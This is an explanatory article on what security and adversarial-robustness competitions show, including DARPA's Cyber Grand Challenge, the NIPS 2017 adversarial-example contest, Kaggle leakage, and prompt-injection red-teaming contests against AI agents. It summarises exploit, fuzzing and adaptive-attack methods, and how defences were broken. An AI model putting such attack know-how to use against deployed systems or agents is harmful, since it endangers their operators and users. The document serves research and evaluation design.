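# What Past Security and Adversarial Robustness Competitions Show About Lasting Progress, and How to Run Them for AI Agents

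## What these competitions test and how to tell whether a result lasted

In security competitions, people or programs they have written try to break into computer systems or protect them, under an organiser's rules and usually for prize money. Governments, companies and universities have run them for decades to speed up work on software security, intrusion detection (spotting attacks in network traffic), cryptography and, more recently, the robustness of machine learning. A competition quickly draws a lot of effort to one problem and produces a ranking that anyone can read, but the ranking doesn't show whether the winning techniques carry over to real targets or real use. Some have carried over, while others won because of something in the rules or the test data.

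An attack is an attempt to make a system do something its owner wants to prevent, and a defence is whatever the owner adds to stop it. Both have to be judged against a threat model, which states what sort of attacker the defence is supposed to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. With a spam filter, for example, the attacker wants to get advertising into inboxes, may or may not have a copy of the filter, and can reword messages but cannot retrain the filter. The setting is white box if the attacker can see the inside of the system and black box if not. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, points out that attack success rates are not comparable across threat models.

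### The main kinds of contest

Capture the flag is the hacking community's own competition format. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. Each team defends a networked computer that runs the same services as the other teams' computers, so a team that finds a flaw in its own copy can repair it and also use it to break into the others. To prove a break-in, the team gives the organisers a secret string, called the flag, that it obtained from the other team's machine. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs played this game without human help.

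Machine-learning researchers have a version with less back-and-forth. Some teams submit attacks, others submit defences, and the organisers run every attack against every defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes one such contest, held for the NIPS 2017 conference. The attacks produced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong.

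Detection contests have no live attacker. The organiser collects examples, such as malicious and harmless programs, releases some with the correct answers, and ranks entrants by how well they predict the withheld answers for the rest. Many such contests run on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

In public red teaming, the defences do not change and anyone may attack them to find their weaknesses. The company Gray Swan ran such a contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how 22 language models worked as AI agents, which act through tools (simulated ones in this contest), while participants tried to make them misbehave. Participants could talk to the agent directly or use prompt injection, placing text in what the agent reads so that it follows the attacker.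 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

Cryptographers use contests to select standards. NIST, the US standards agency, chose the Advanced Encryption Standard by inviting anyone to submit a cipher, letting other cryptographers attack the submissions in public, and narrowing the field round by round. The reward for winning is adoption, so these contests are unusual in making real use part of their design.

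### Why a good score means less in security

An ordinary machine-learning test is a fair forecast because the future resembles the test. The tester draws training and test examples at random from the same source, measures the average error on the examples that the model has not seen, and expects about the same error on the next batch. An attacker spoils the forecast by choosing the inputs. Carlini and colleagues write the quantity that matters then as

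$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer and *L* is the size of the error. For each input, the attacker picks the altered version *x′* that causes the largest error, within a distance ε of the original. An attacker searches for this worst case deliberately, and random sampling is a poor way to find it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

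Testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by running the best attacks they have. The resulting score is optimistic, because a better attack can only lower it. Opponents find better attacks by studying the defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat is called an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences for language models. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

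Mathematical proof would be better evidence, but it covers only attacks that fit its assumptions. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* of the encryption contest describes DFC, a candidate cipher whose designers had proved it secure against some forms of attack under a certain model. Other cryptographers responded with attacks outside that model, which worked on reduced versions of the cipher. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a contest is a useful intermediate between a proof and a designer's own tests, because the attacks come from independent teams who want to win. That seems right if the rules let those teams do what a real attacker would do.

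### Three ways a win can depend on the contest

Contestants can tune their entries to a test set if they are scored on it repeatedly. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so an entrant who keeps whatever raises the score ends up fitting the quirks of those particular examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes Kaggle's remedy, which is to split the test set in two. One part is used for a public leaderboard during the contest, and the other, private part decides the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, in which the leader on the public board had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to improve the public score and finished eighth on the private one.

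A win can also rest on clues that exist only in the contest's data or environment. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find alien signals in radio-telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct label and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so contestants could work out the labels from the timestamps. The code that generated the artificial signals also used 16-bit numbers, while the real background used 32-bit ones, and contestants could tell the two apart by the tiny statistical difference this created.

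The same thing happens in security research without anyone meaning to cheat. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96% of the malicious apps, but 85% when they replaced those with malicious apps from Google's store. One of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell where apps came from.

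Finally, the rules may have kept the opponents from adapting. A defence that wins against attacks written before anyone had seen it has passed a much easier test than it will face in use. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests necessary but "of very limited utility", and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise argues that a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

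### What 120 Kaggle contests show about tuning

Machine-learning courses warn about tuning to the test set more than any other danger, and it is also the danger with the best data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle normally shuffles the public and private test examples together, and entrants submit predictions for all of them without knowing which is which. The private score therefore measures performance on similar examples that entrants had not tuned to, and the gap between the two scores estimates how far they had tuned to the public one.

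The researchers looked most closely at 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, submissions that did better on the public part did correspondingly better on the private part. Among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should be worst, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point in the four contests with the most entries, one of which drew 35,000. A stricter test found that the gaps were larger than a random split would be expected to produce, especially among the top entries. So some tuning probably happened, but too little to change the conclusions about which entries were good. Results were similar in the other 86 contests, which used four other scoring measures, but the researchers had only aggregate scores for these and could not calculate the statistical uncertainty.

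The organisers' choices usually explained the large gaps that did appear. Of the five outliers among the 34 accuracy contests, three had test sets of 500 examples or fewer, and two had data that the organisers had not split at random. One outlier among the remaining contests, Microsoft Malware Prediction, was about security. It drew 43,702 submissions, and Roelofs and colleagues note that its private data contained extreme values that the public data lacked. Microsoft's earlier 2015 malware contest was not an outlier.

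*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, includes more discouraging plots, in which public scores diverge from private ones. But it chose half of the plotted contests because they had the largest gaps, so the plots are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

That reassurance depends on the test set being large enough. Roelofs and colleagues suggest about 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and newer tests are often far smaller. ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported some 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Test sets can now also leak into training data. Sculley and colleagues found that every major language model they had tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail.

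The study could not detect two problems that matter just as much for security, leaked information and opponents who adapt. If a timestamp gives away the answer, it does so in both the public and private test data, so both scores rise and no gap appears. Kaggle contests also have no opponents trying to defeat the submitted models. If tuning is usually a minor problem, then accidental clues and opponents who could not adapt become likelier reasons for a security result not to last. This is an argument by elimination, since the study measured neither, but people close to the data lean the same way. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between test data and later data are the more pressing problem. Sculley and colleagues, nearly all of them Kaggle staff, accept the finding on tuning and call leaked information the biggest pitfall, citing a list of embarrassing cases from their own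 contests.

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half had tested only in the laboratory and more than half had an inadequate threat model. They also found that 73% had used information in training that would not be available in practice, sometimes from the test set itself. This last figure contrasts with the Kaggle result, probably because researchers hold their own test data, while a contest organiser keeps the answers from the contestants.

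### Four questions to ask of a winning technique

1. Does it hold against an opponent who knows it?
2. Does it work on targets that nobody made for the contest?
3. Does anyone use it?
4. Does it still hold a year or more later?

Results for attacks and defences need to be judged separately because, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that it is secure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Each success shows that an attacker could break that model in that scenario. The 263,000 failures show much less, since the next attempt might work. As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which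 a defence should make a visible difference, so that a test can prove the claim wrong.

For a defence, the best available answer to the first question is a record of failed attempts by skilled people who had its full design, ample time and computing power, and a reason to succeed. They should have the design because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that defenders should assume the opponent knows how the defence works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. For an attack, the matching evidence is whether it or its variants still work once defenders have seen it. If a one-line filter stops them all, the attack exploited an isolated mistake, but if variants keep getting through, it exploited a weakness in the defence's approach.

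Answering the second question requires running the technique, unchanged, on software, data or models from elsewhere. The builders of one Cyber Grand Challenge finalist acknowledged that the contest's prototypes would perform worse on real software. The usual check for an attack is whether it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds on a model it was not developed against. The organisers of the prompt-injection contest published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen, an openly available model, but had worked on none of the closed models.

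Evidence of use should come from people other than the winners, such as maintainers who accept a program's repairs, companies that ship the method, or researchers who build on the code. Publishing the code is not enough. The finalists in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge released theirs, but *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026) still reports barriers to adoption, because the systems need computing resources and an environment that ordinary projects do not have. Sometimes only part of a system is adopted. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that DARPA's earlier contest greatly improved angr, their toolkit for analysing programs, and that labs and companies around the world now use those improvements. However, use is weak evidence that a defence works. Organisations everywhere require long, complicated and regularly changed passwords, but Herley could find no testable evidence for these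 rules.

Only repeating the test against current opponents can answer the last question, and for AI the opponents change fast. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing AI hackers. A defence that held in 2025 has not been tested against attackers like these. An attack, by contrast, may have been useful even if it no longer works after a year, provided it stopped working because someone fixed the flaw it exposed.

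## Choosing the target: purpose-built programs or real software

An organiser first has to decide what the contestants will attack and defend. Software written for the contest is easy to score, because its authors know where the flaws are, but a technique that works on it may fail on software that people use. DARPA chose purpose-built software for its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016. The organisers and contestants have published enough about it to show the benefits and drawbacks of that choice.

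Skilled analysts often took weeks or months to find software flaws by hand, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014). DARPA wanted programs, which it called cyber reasoning systems, that would find flaws, prove they were real and repair them without human help. More than 100 teams entered, and a qualifying round in June 2015 cut them to seven. The finalists' systems played capture the flag against each other in Las Vegas in August 2016 for a first prize of $2 million.

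### DECREE and its 213 flawed programs

The contest's programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the purpose. Programs use system calls to request what they can't do alone, such as sending data over a network, from the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, as Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out, while DECREE has seven. DECREE's calls let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random numbers. DECREE has no files to read or write.

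DARPA simplified the operating system, DECREE, because many program analysis tools simulate a program instead of running it, so their builders have to model what every system call does. Modelling seven calls takes far less work than modelling 300. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team's members at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish, which came third. Many of the team thought that DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

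DECREE also made the contest safer. DARPA described it as incompatible with any other software. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by a member of the second-place team, notes that the contestants' systems would therefore have been useless if they had escaped.

DARPA had 213 programs written for DECREE, 131 for the qualifying round and 82 for the final. They were small network services with deliberate flaws, and contestants received them compiled, without source code. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains how the organisers used them for scoring. Each program's author had to supply a proof of vulnerability for every planted flaw, meaning an input that demonstrates the flaw, usually by crashing the program. The author also supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test cases with the correct responses. The organisers could then check automatically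 whether a repaired program resisted a known attack and still worked correctly. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so a contest on real software can't be scored in quite this way.

The purpose-built programs were less realistic than real software, which caused trouble even inside the contest. Some used so little memory that a repair needing slightly more could lose all its points for performance. To leave some room, the organisers padded every program with a PDF file and code that computed a checksum over it. Teams worked out that they could delete both and use the freed room for general-purpose defences. The organisers had hoped tight limits would force teams to fix the individual flaws, but Price and colleagues concluded that such limits can't do this on small programs.

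### How the systems found flaws

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Team Shellphish says every competitor used the same fuzzer, AFL. AFL records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and alters them further. It is fast, but a program that requires a particular password can stop it, because random changes will almost never produce the right one.

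Symbolic execution gets past such checks by treating the input as an unknown and recording what each branch of the program requires of it. A constraint solver then calculates an input that meets all the requirements. For example, if the program continues only when four bytes have a certain value, the solver finds that value directly. But the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of branches, so symbolic execution on its own soon has too many to follow.

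Shellphish combined the two methods in a tool called Driller, which works in a loop:

1. AFL generates inputs and keeps those that reach new code.
2. The symbolic executor retraces the path that each of these inputs took.
3. Wherever that path passes a branch leading to code that AFL has not reached, the solver looks for an input that would take the branch.
4. Driller gives the new inputs to AFL, which alters them to explore the code behind the branch.

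Driller therefore does the slow algebra only along paths that the fuzzer has already found interesting.

The eventual winner, Mayhem, used a similar mixture. It came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, ForAllSecure co-founder Brumley (2018) reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. He adds that the figures count only the method that made the final discovery. Often the fuzzer found a flaw in a promising part of the program that the symbolic executor had reached first.

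DARPA supplied recordings of network traffic from ordinary use of the programs, and GrammaTech's system, Xandra, used them in an unusual way. Replaying a recording could take a fuzzer deep into a program, but some programs issued a random login code in each session, so the replay failed at the login. Xandra looked for strings in the recording that the program had sent and the user had repeated, and replaced them with the code from the current session.

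A crash was enough to prove a flaw in the qualifying round. In the final, a system had to take control of the crash or read secret data from memory. In a simple example from Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, a program sets aside 20 bytes for a user's name, and the next four bytes hold the address from which the program will continue. A longer name overwrites the address and crashes the program. Mechanical Phish would work out which input bytes had ended up in the address, then ask the solver for an input that put attack code in the first 20 bytes and the location of that code in the next four. It had recipes like this for different kinds of crash. The system found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 working attacks. Team Shellphish traced part of the gap to software bugs and scheduling problems. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also blame the recipes, which, unlike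 a human attacker, could not set up a program's memory before triggering the flaw.

### Ninth place with 94 programs repaired

In both stages, the score for each program was the product of three numbers. Availability measured whether the repaired program still worked and how much it had slowed down or grown. Security measured whether the program resisted attack, and evaluation was higher if a system proved that a flaw existed. The organisers multiplied them so that no team could win by excelling at one task and neglecting the others.

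Multiplicative scoring can be severe, as the security company Trail of Bits found. In the 24-hour qualifying round, its system found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs and rewrote 94 to remove flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). It ranked second for flaws found but came ninth overall and did not qualify. Mechanical Phish qualified despite crashing only 42 programs and protecting 49.

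The performance rule, which counted toward availability, accounted for the difference. A repaired program could use up to 10% more processor time or memory than the original without penalty. Beyond that the score fell steeply, reaching zero when either doubled. In the official measurements, Trail of Bits' median overhead was 76% for processor time and 28% for memory. The company's own tests had shown memory to be the bigger problem, so it had reduced memory use even though this increased processor time. By its own measurements it had scored 106 points, enough for second place, but its official score was 21.36.

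DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could game them. Teams could try them at two practice events, but Trail of Bits did not have its repair software fully working until after the second. A penalty for slow repairs makes sense, since users won't install a repair that makes their software very slow. Keeping the measure secret is harder to defend, because the ranking then depended partly on how well each team had guessed it. Price and colleagues, too, now advise organisers to make their metrics transparent.

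The qualifying round also gave some repairs too much credit. Only crashes counted, and Team Shellphish found that at least one team that qualified had replaced crashing instructions with a command to exit, so the program still stopped working when attacked but technically didn't crash. The organisers' test attacks were fixed in advance, so a repair could often defeat them just by rearranging the program's memory.

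### When a repair costs more than it saves

The final lasted 96 rounds. In each round a system scored the following for every program in play:

$$\text{points} = 100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

- Availability ran from 0 to 1, and the allowance for extra processor time and memory was now 5%.
- Security was 2 if no opponent broke into the system's copy of the program in that round, and 1 if any did.
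- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents whose copies the system broke into.

When a system replaced a program to repair it, that round counted as downtime, with an availability of zero, and opponents could download the new version and study it. Price and colleagues say this was meant to reflect how costly downtime is in practice and to discourage frequent replacement.

Suppose a system has no attack of its own on a program, so its evaluation score is 1, and its repair works perfectly without slowing the program down.

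| | Leave the program alone | Repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can break in | 200 points every round | 0 in the first round, then 200 |
| An opponent breaks in every round | 100 points every round | 0 in the first round, then 200 |

A team that repairs a program nobody can break into loses 200 points and never recovers them. If an opponent is already breaking in, the team loses 100 points in the first round after the repair, regains them in the second and gains 100 in every later round. A repair made in advance has to prevent break-ins in at least three later rounds for the team to gain points overall. If the repair also slows the program down, the team does worse, because an availability of 0.9 takes away another 20 points in each round without a break-in.

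Scores from the third round show the effect. In *The Only Winning Move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) reconstructed the game from DARPA's published data. Fourteen programs were in play, and the contestants had working attacks on two of them. A system that did nothing would have earned 100 points for each of those two and 200 for each of the other 12, a total of 2,600. Mechanical Phish, whose policy was to repair every program as early as it could, scored 850.

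Shellphish had chosen that policy because it expected attacks on about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifying round. But the seven systems together broke into only 20 of the 82. Mechanical Phish was the hardest system to break into, with successful attacks on just 12 of its programs, but it lost around 17,000 points to downtime. Shellphish later recalculated its score of 254,452 under other policies. If it had never repaired anything, it would have earned 267,065 points and second place. If it had repaired programs only after launching its own attacks on them, it would have earned 271,506 and beaten Mayhem's winning 270,042.

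A system that neither attacked nor repaired anything would have come third. Team Shellphish estimates that it would have scored 255,678, and fuzyll estimates 258,500. Both estimates could be somewhat too high, because attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against the idle system. Team Shellphish doubts there were many such attacks, because Mayhem repaired only ten programs.

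Mayhem was more selective. It generated its own tests for each program, compared several candidate repairs and measured how much each slowed the program down. If the slowdown was above about 5%, it might keep the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack. Mayhem broke down halfway through the final and captured nothing after round 49, but it still won because of its early lead and the points that a system collected even while idle.

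The organisers could have tested defences better, though fuzyll thinks the design was sound and the do-nothing result shows how hard the problem was. The problem was hard, but the organisers also had a working attack for every planted flaw and did not use these attacks in the final, because they expected them to fail against repaired programs after the first round. Opponents launched so few attacks that a system had no reason to repair most programs. Price and colleagues now think that using the organisers' attacks might have encouraged teams to deploy defences and would have shown more of what the repair software could do. The main benefit of an artificial target is that its flaws are known, and the scoring in the final made little use of them.

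### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem then competed against human teams in the annual capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), adopted DARPA's format and DECREE that year so that the winning machine could take part. Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The 14th-placed team had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days, but he does not explain why it fell behind.

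One contest is only a rough measure, and this one favoured the machine because the human teams had to work with an operating system and an interface designed for cyber reasoning systems. Mayhem was still better at some things. Brumley recalls a line of code that a human team suspected but couldn't exploit because the program state was too complicated to work out. Mayhem produced an attack in a fraction of a second.

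Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest and ran Mechanical Phish alongside its members. The system used the inputs they gave each program as starting points for its own search. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, it built on human input to discover more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found. The contest's rules had excluded this way of working, and the team went on to study it.

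### What carried over to ordinary software

The combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution has the best claim to have carried over to real software. After the final, an engineer at ForAllSecure tried Mayhem on objdump, a common tool for inspecting compiled programs. Other people had already fuzzed the library behind it heavily, and new bug reports had become rare. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* lists 12 flaws found in about 60 hours of testing on one workstation. All 12 have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The company chose the target because it looked promising and reported the results itself, but the library's maintainer accepted the bug reports and fixed the flaws.

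The contest deserves only part of the credit. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had reported 1,200 crashes in programs for Debian, a version of Linux, before ForAllSecure prepared for the contest. The contest led to thousands of hours of further work over two years, much of it on the symbolic executor. ForAllSecure went on to sell Mayhem as a product.

Shellphish released Driller for free as a separate tool, along with angr, the widely used program-analysis toolkit described in the previous section. It also released all of Mechanical Phish, but that system could handle Linux programs only if they used very few system calls. The team extended its method for rewriting compiled programs to ordinary Linux software and used it successfully on small programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues do not recommend it for large ones, because it is harder to tell instructions from data in them and a wrong guess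 can break the program. The individual methods therefore carried over to real software better than the complete system did, as one would expect if DECREE had removed much of the difficulty of real software.

The flawed programs were also useful after the contest, because researchers who build tools for finding flaws need test programs whose flaws they already know. The contest had produced more than 200 such programs. Few existing tools could run on DECREE, so Trail of Bits converted the programs to run on ordinary operating systems. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) suggests that this collection may prove the most useful result of the contest. The published version, *cb multios*, includes the tests, the repairs and the inputs that trigger the flaws. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive also offers the contestants' submissions and scores. In *Behind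 CGC* (2019), Makowski, who had helped run the contest, said that its tools and data were still contributing to research three years after the final.

Much of what the teams built for defence had no use elsewhere. Mechanical Phish put a back door in every program it repaired, so that it could break into any rival that copied the repair. It also added code that froze a popular emulator, to stop rivals from analysing its repairs. This code broke the organisers' live display. Another team planted a fake flaw that looked easy to exploit but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several opponents attacked it without success. One team's attacks ended in an infinite loop meant to slow down the victim's other programs. The teams' policies on when to repair were just as specific to the contest, since they depended on how many points a team lost for a round of downtime.

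### Were the methods near their limit?

After the final, it was reasonable to think that these techniques had little room to improve. The seven teams' scores were close, and GrammaTech found that many teams had attacked in similar ways. The seven teams together had broken into fewer than a quarter of a set of small programs with planted flaws. Brumley, who was selling the technology, acknowledged that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw its builders programmed it to look for.

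The objdump result counts against the strong version of this argument, because the methods still found flaws in software people use that earlier fuzzing had missed. The weaker version has held up better, since the OpenAI models that beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in 2026 are language models and did not come from refining the 2016 systems. Fuzzing and symbolic execution may well have been unable to match human hackers by themselves, but that did not mean automated hacking in general was near its limit.

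### Choosing between artificial and real targets

The four questions from the previous section have different answers for attack and defence. The contest provides surprisingly little evidence about whether the repair techniques hold against an opponent who knows them. The repairs survived partly because hardly anyone examined them closely. Every team could download its rivals' repaired programs, but Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival had introduced by accident. Team Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on these programs for fear of traps like its own, and knew of no team that did run such analysis.

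The methods for finding flaws do better on the other questions. They worked on objdump, a program not written for the contest, and other researchers and companies adopted angr. The evidence that they lasted extends to 2017 for Mayhem's results and to 2019 for the contest's tools and data. The repair methods have no comparable record on large programs.

An organiser should therefore use purpose-built targets when existing tools can't yet handle real software, or when scoring needs flaws that are known in advance. DARPA had both reasons in 2014. But a contest that uses only such targets leaves others to find out afterwards whether the systems work on real software, and in DARPA's case it was mostly the contestants who did. A better plan is to add some real, unmodified programs, keep them hidden until the systems are final, and report the results on them separately. On the artificial programs,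 the organisers' known attacks should count towards the score, so that defences are tested even if the contestants' attacks are weak. DARPA moved towards real software in its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Its scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), covers both planted flaws and zero-days, which are real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

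## Deciding what attackers know and who moves last

After choosing a target, an organiser has to decide how much attackers may learn about the defences and whether they can change their attacks afterwards. Teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge could download each other's repaired programs, though hardly anyone studied them. Attackers in the NIPS 2017 contest on adversarial images had no such access to the defences. About six months later, researchers who had the winning defence's code broke it completely.

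### The NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain ran the contest for the NIPS machine-learning conference. Defenders submitted image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Attackers submitted programs that altered pictures to cause either any wrong label (a non-targeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Kurakin and colleagues count 107 defences, 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks in the final round.

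The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs for the final and kept them secret. Contestants had another 1,000 to practise on. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and an attack could change each value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16. The organisers picked one of these limits at random for each batch of 100 images and reduced any larger change to that limit.

Attackers could not query the defences they would face, so they had to develop their attacks on other models and hope that the attacks transferred. Entries for all three tracks were due on 1 October 2017. Teams could test their entries in three practice rounds before that, but neither side could study the other's final entries and respond.

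The organisers scored each defence *d* as

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

Here *A* is the set of attacks, *N* is the number of images, *a(I<sub>k</sub>)* is image *k* after attack *a* has altered it, and *y<sub>k</sub>* is the correct label. The square bracket equals 1 if the defence gives that label and 0 otherwise, so the score is the defence's average accuracy over all attacks and images. A non-targeted attack earned a point for each image on which it fooled a defence, and a targeted attack earned one only if the defence gave the target label.

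### How the two best defences worked

The winning team, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, treated an adversarial example as an ordinary image with added noise and tried to remove the noise before classifying the image. The obvious method, training a neural network to restore the original pixels, didn't work well, as Liao, Liang and colleagues found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). In one test with the largest changes, their pixel denoiser removed more than 60% of the noise, but the classifier still got only about 14% of the images right, the same as with no denoiser, because its successive layers amplified the remaining noise.

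The team therefore trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's response to the image instead of the pixels. It minimised

$$L=\lVert f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

where *x* is the original image, *x̂* is the denoised one and *f<sub>l</sub>* is the output of a layer near the end of the classifier. The denoiser could leave some noise in the picture as long as that noise no longer affected the classification. For the contest, the team trained it on 20,000 images that they had altered with known attacks.

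The runners-up resized each image to a random width between 310 and 330 pixels, up from the 299 their classifier normally took, then padded it to 331 with a blank border of random width on each side. They averaged the classifier's predictions over 30 such arrangements. They reasoned that an attack depends on the exact position of pixels, which an attacker can't know in advance if the arrangement is random. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that even with only four possible paddings, attacks that took many small steps transferred poorly from one padding to another.

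The runners-up also used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The adversarially trained classifier scored 77.3% alone and 92.4% with the random resizing and padding.

### A 95% average and a 12% worst case

After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most. Kurakin and colleagues give both figures:

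| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guided denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Smoothing the image with a median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes's entry | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Moraes would have won if the organisers had ranked defences by their worst case. The actual winner correctly labelled 691,044 of 725,000 altered images, which works out to 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. The attack that cut its accuracy to 11.8% lowered its average by only about 0.6 percentage points, because it was one of 145.

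A defence's average score over all the attacks entered estimates how it will do against a randomly chosen entry, and that average rises when people enter more weak attacks. Real attackers keep whichever attack works, so the defence's worst score is much closer to what a defender should expect.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend a stricter measure, which uses the most successful attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools a defence on half the images and another fools it on the other half. The defence's accuracy against its worst single attack is 50%, but an attacker who has both can fool it on every image. An organiser who already runs every attack against every defence can calculate the stricter measure from those results and publish it next to the average.

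### What happened when attackers knew the defences

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the winning denoiser using the code and trained model that its designers had released. They used projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly makes small changes to the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within the limit. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran the method on it without modification. Accuracy fell to 0% with colour changes of at most 4, the smallest limit in the contest. They could also make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time.

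Liao and colleagues reported good results against what they called white-box attacks. These attacks used full knowledge of the classifier but ignored the denoiser in front of it, and Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that "oblivious attacks" would be the correct name. Carlini and Wagner had introduced that term in 2017 for an extremely weak attacker, to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. Athalye and Carlini reply that many older defences already stop oblivious attackers and that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence.

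The random resizing and padding failed too. Its designers' strongest attack tried to fool a small, fixed set of arrangements at once and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more arrangements as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues avoided going through them all by sampling a few at random at each step. They averaged the directions that increased the error and moved the image that way. Accuracy fell to 0% with colour changes of about 8, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

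They attacked the published method on an ordinary classifier. The contest entry used an adversarially trained classifier and averaged over 30 arrangements, so it might have held up somewhat better. The result still shows that randomness alone would not stop an informed attacker.

### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the error. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust, which Kurakin and colleagues call gradient masking. The boundaries between "cat" and "dog" stay more or less where they were, so the adversarial examples still exist, and the attacker has lost only the usual way of finding them. The attacker can often create adversarial examples on a similar model whose gradient works, then use them against the defended model.

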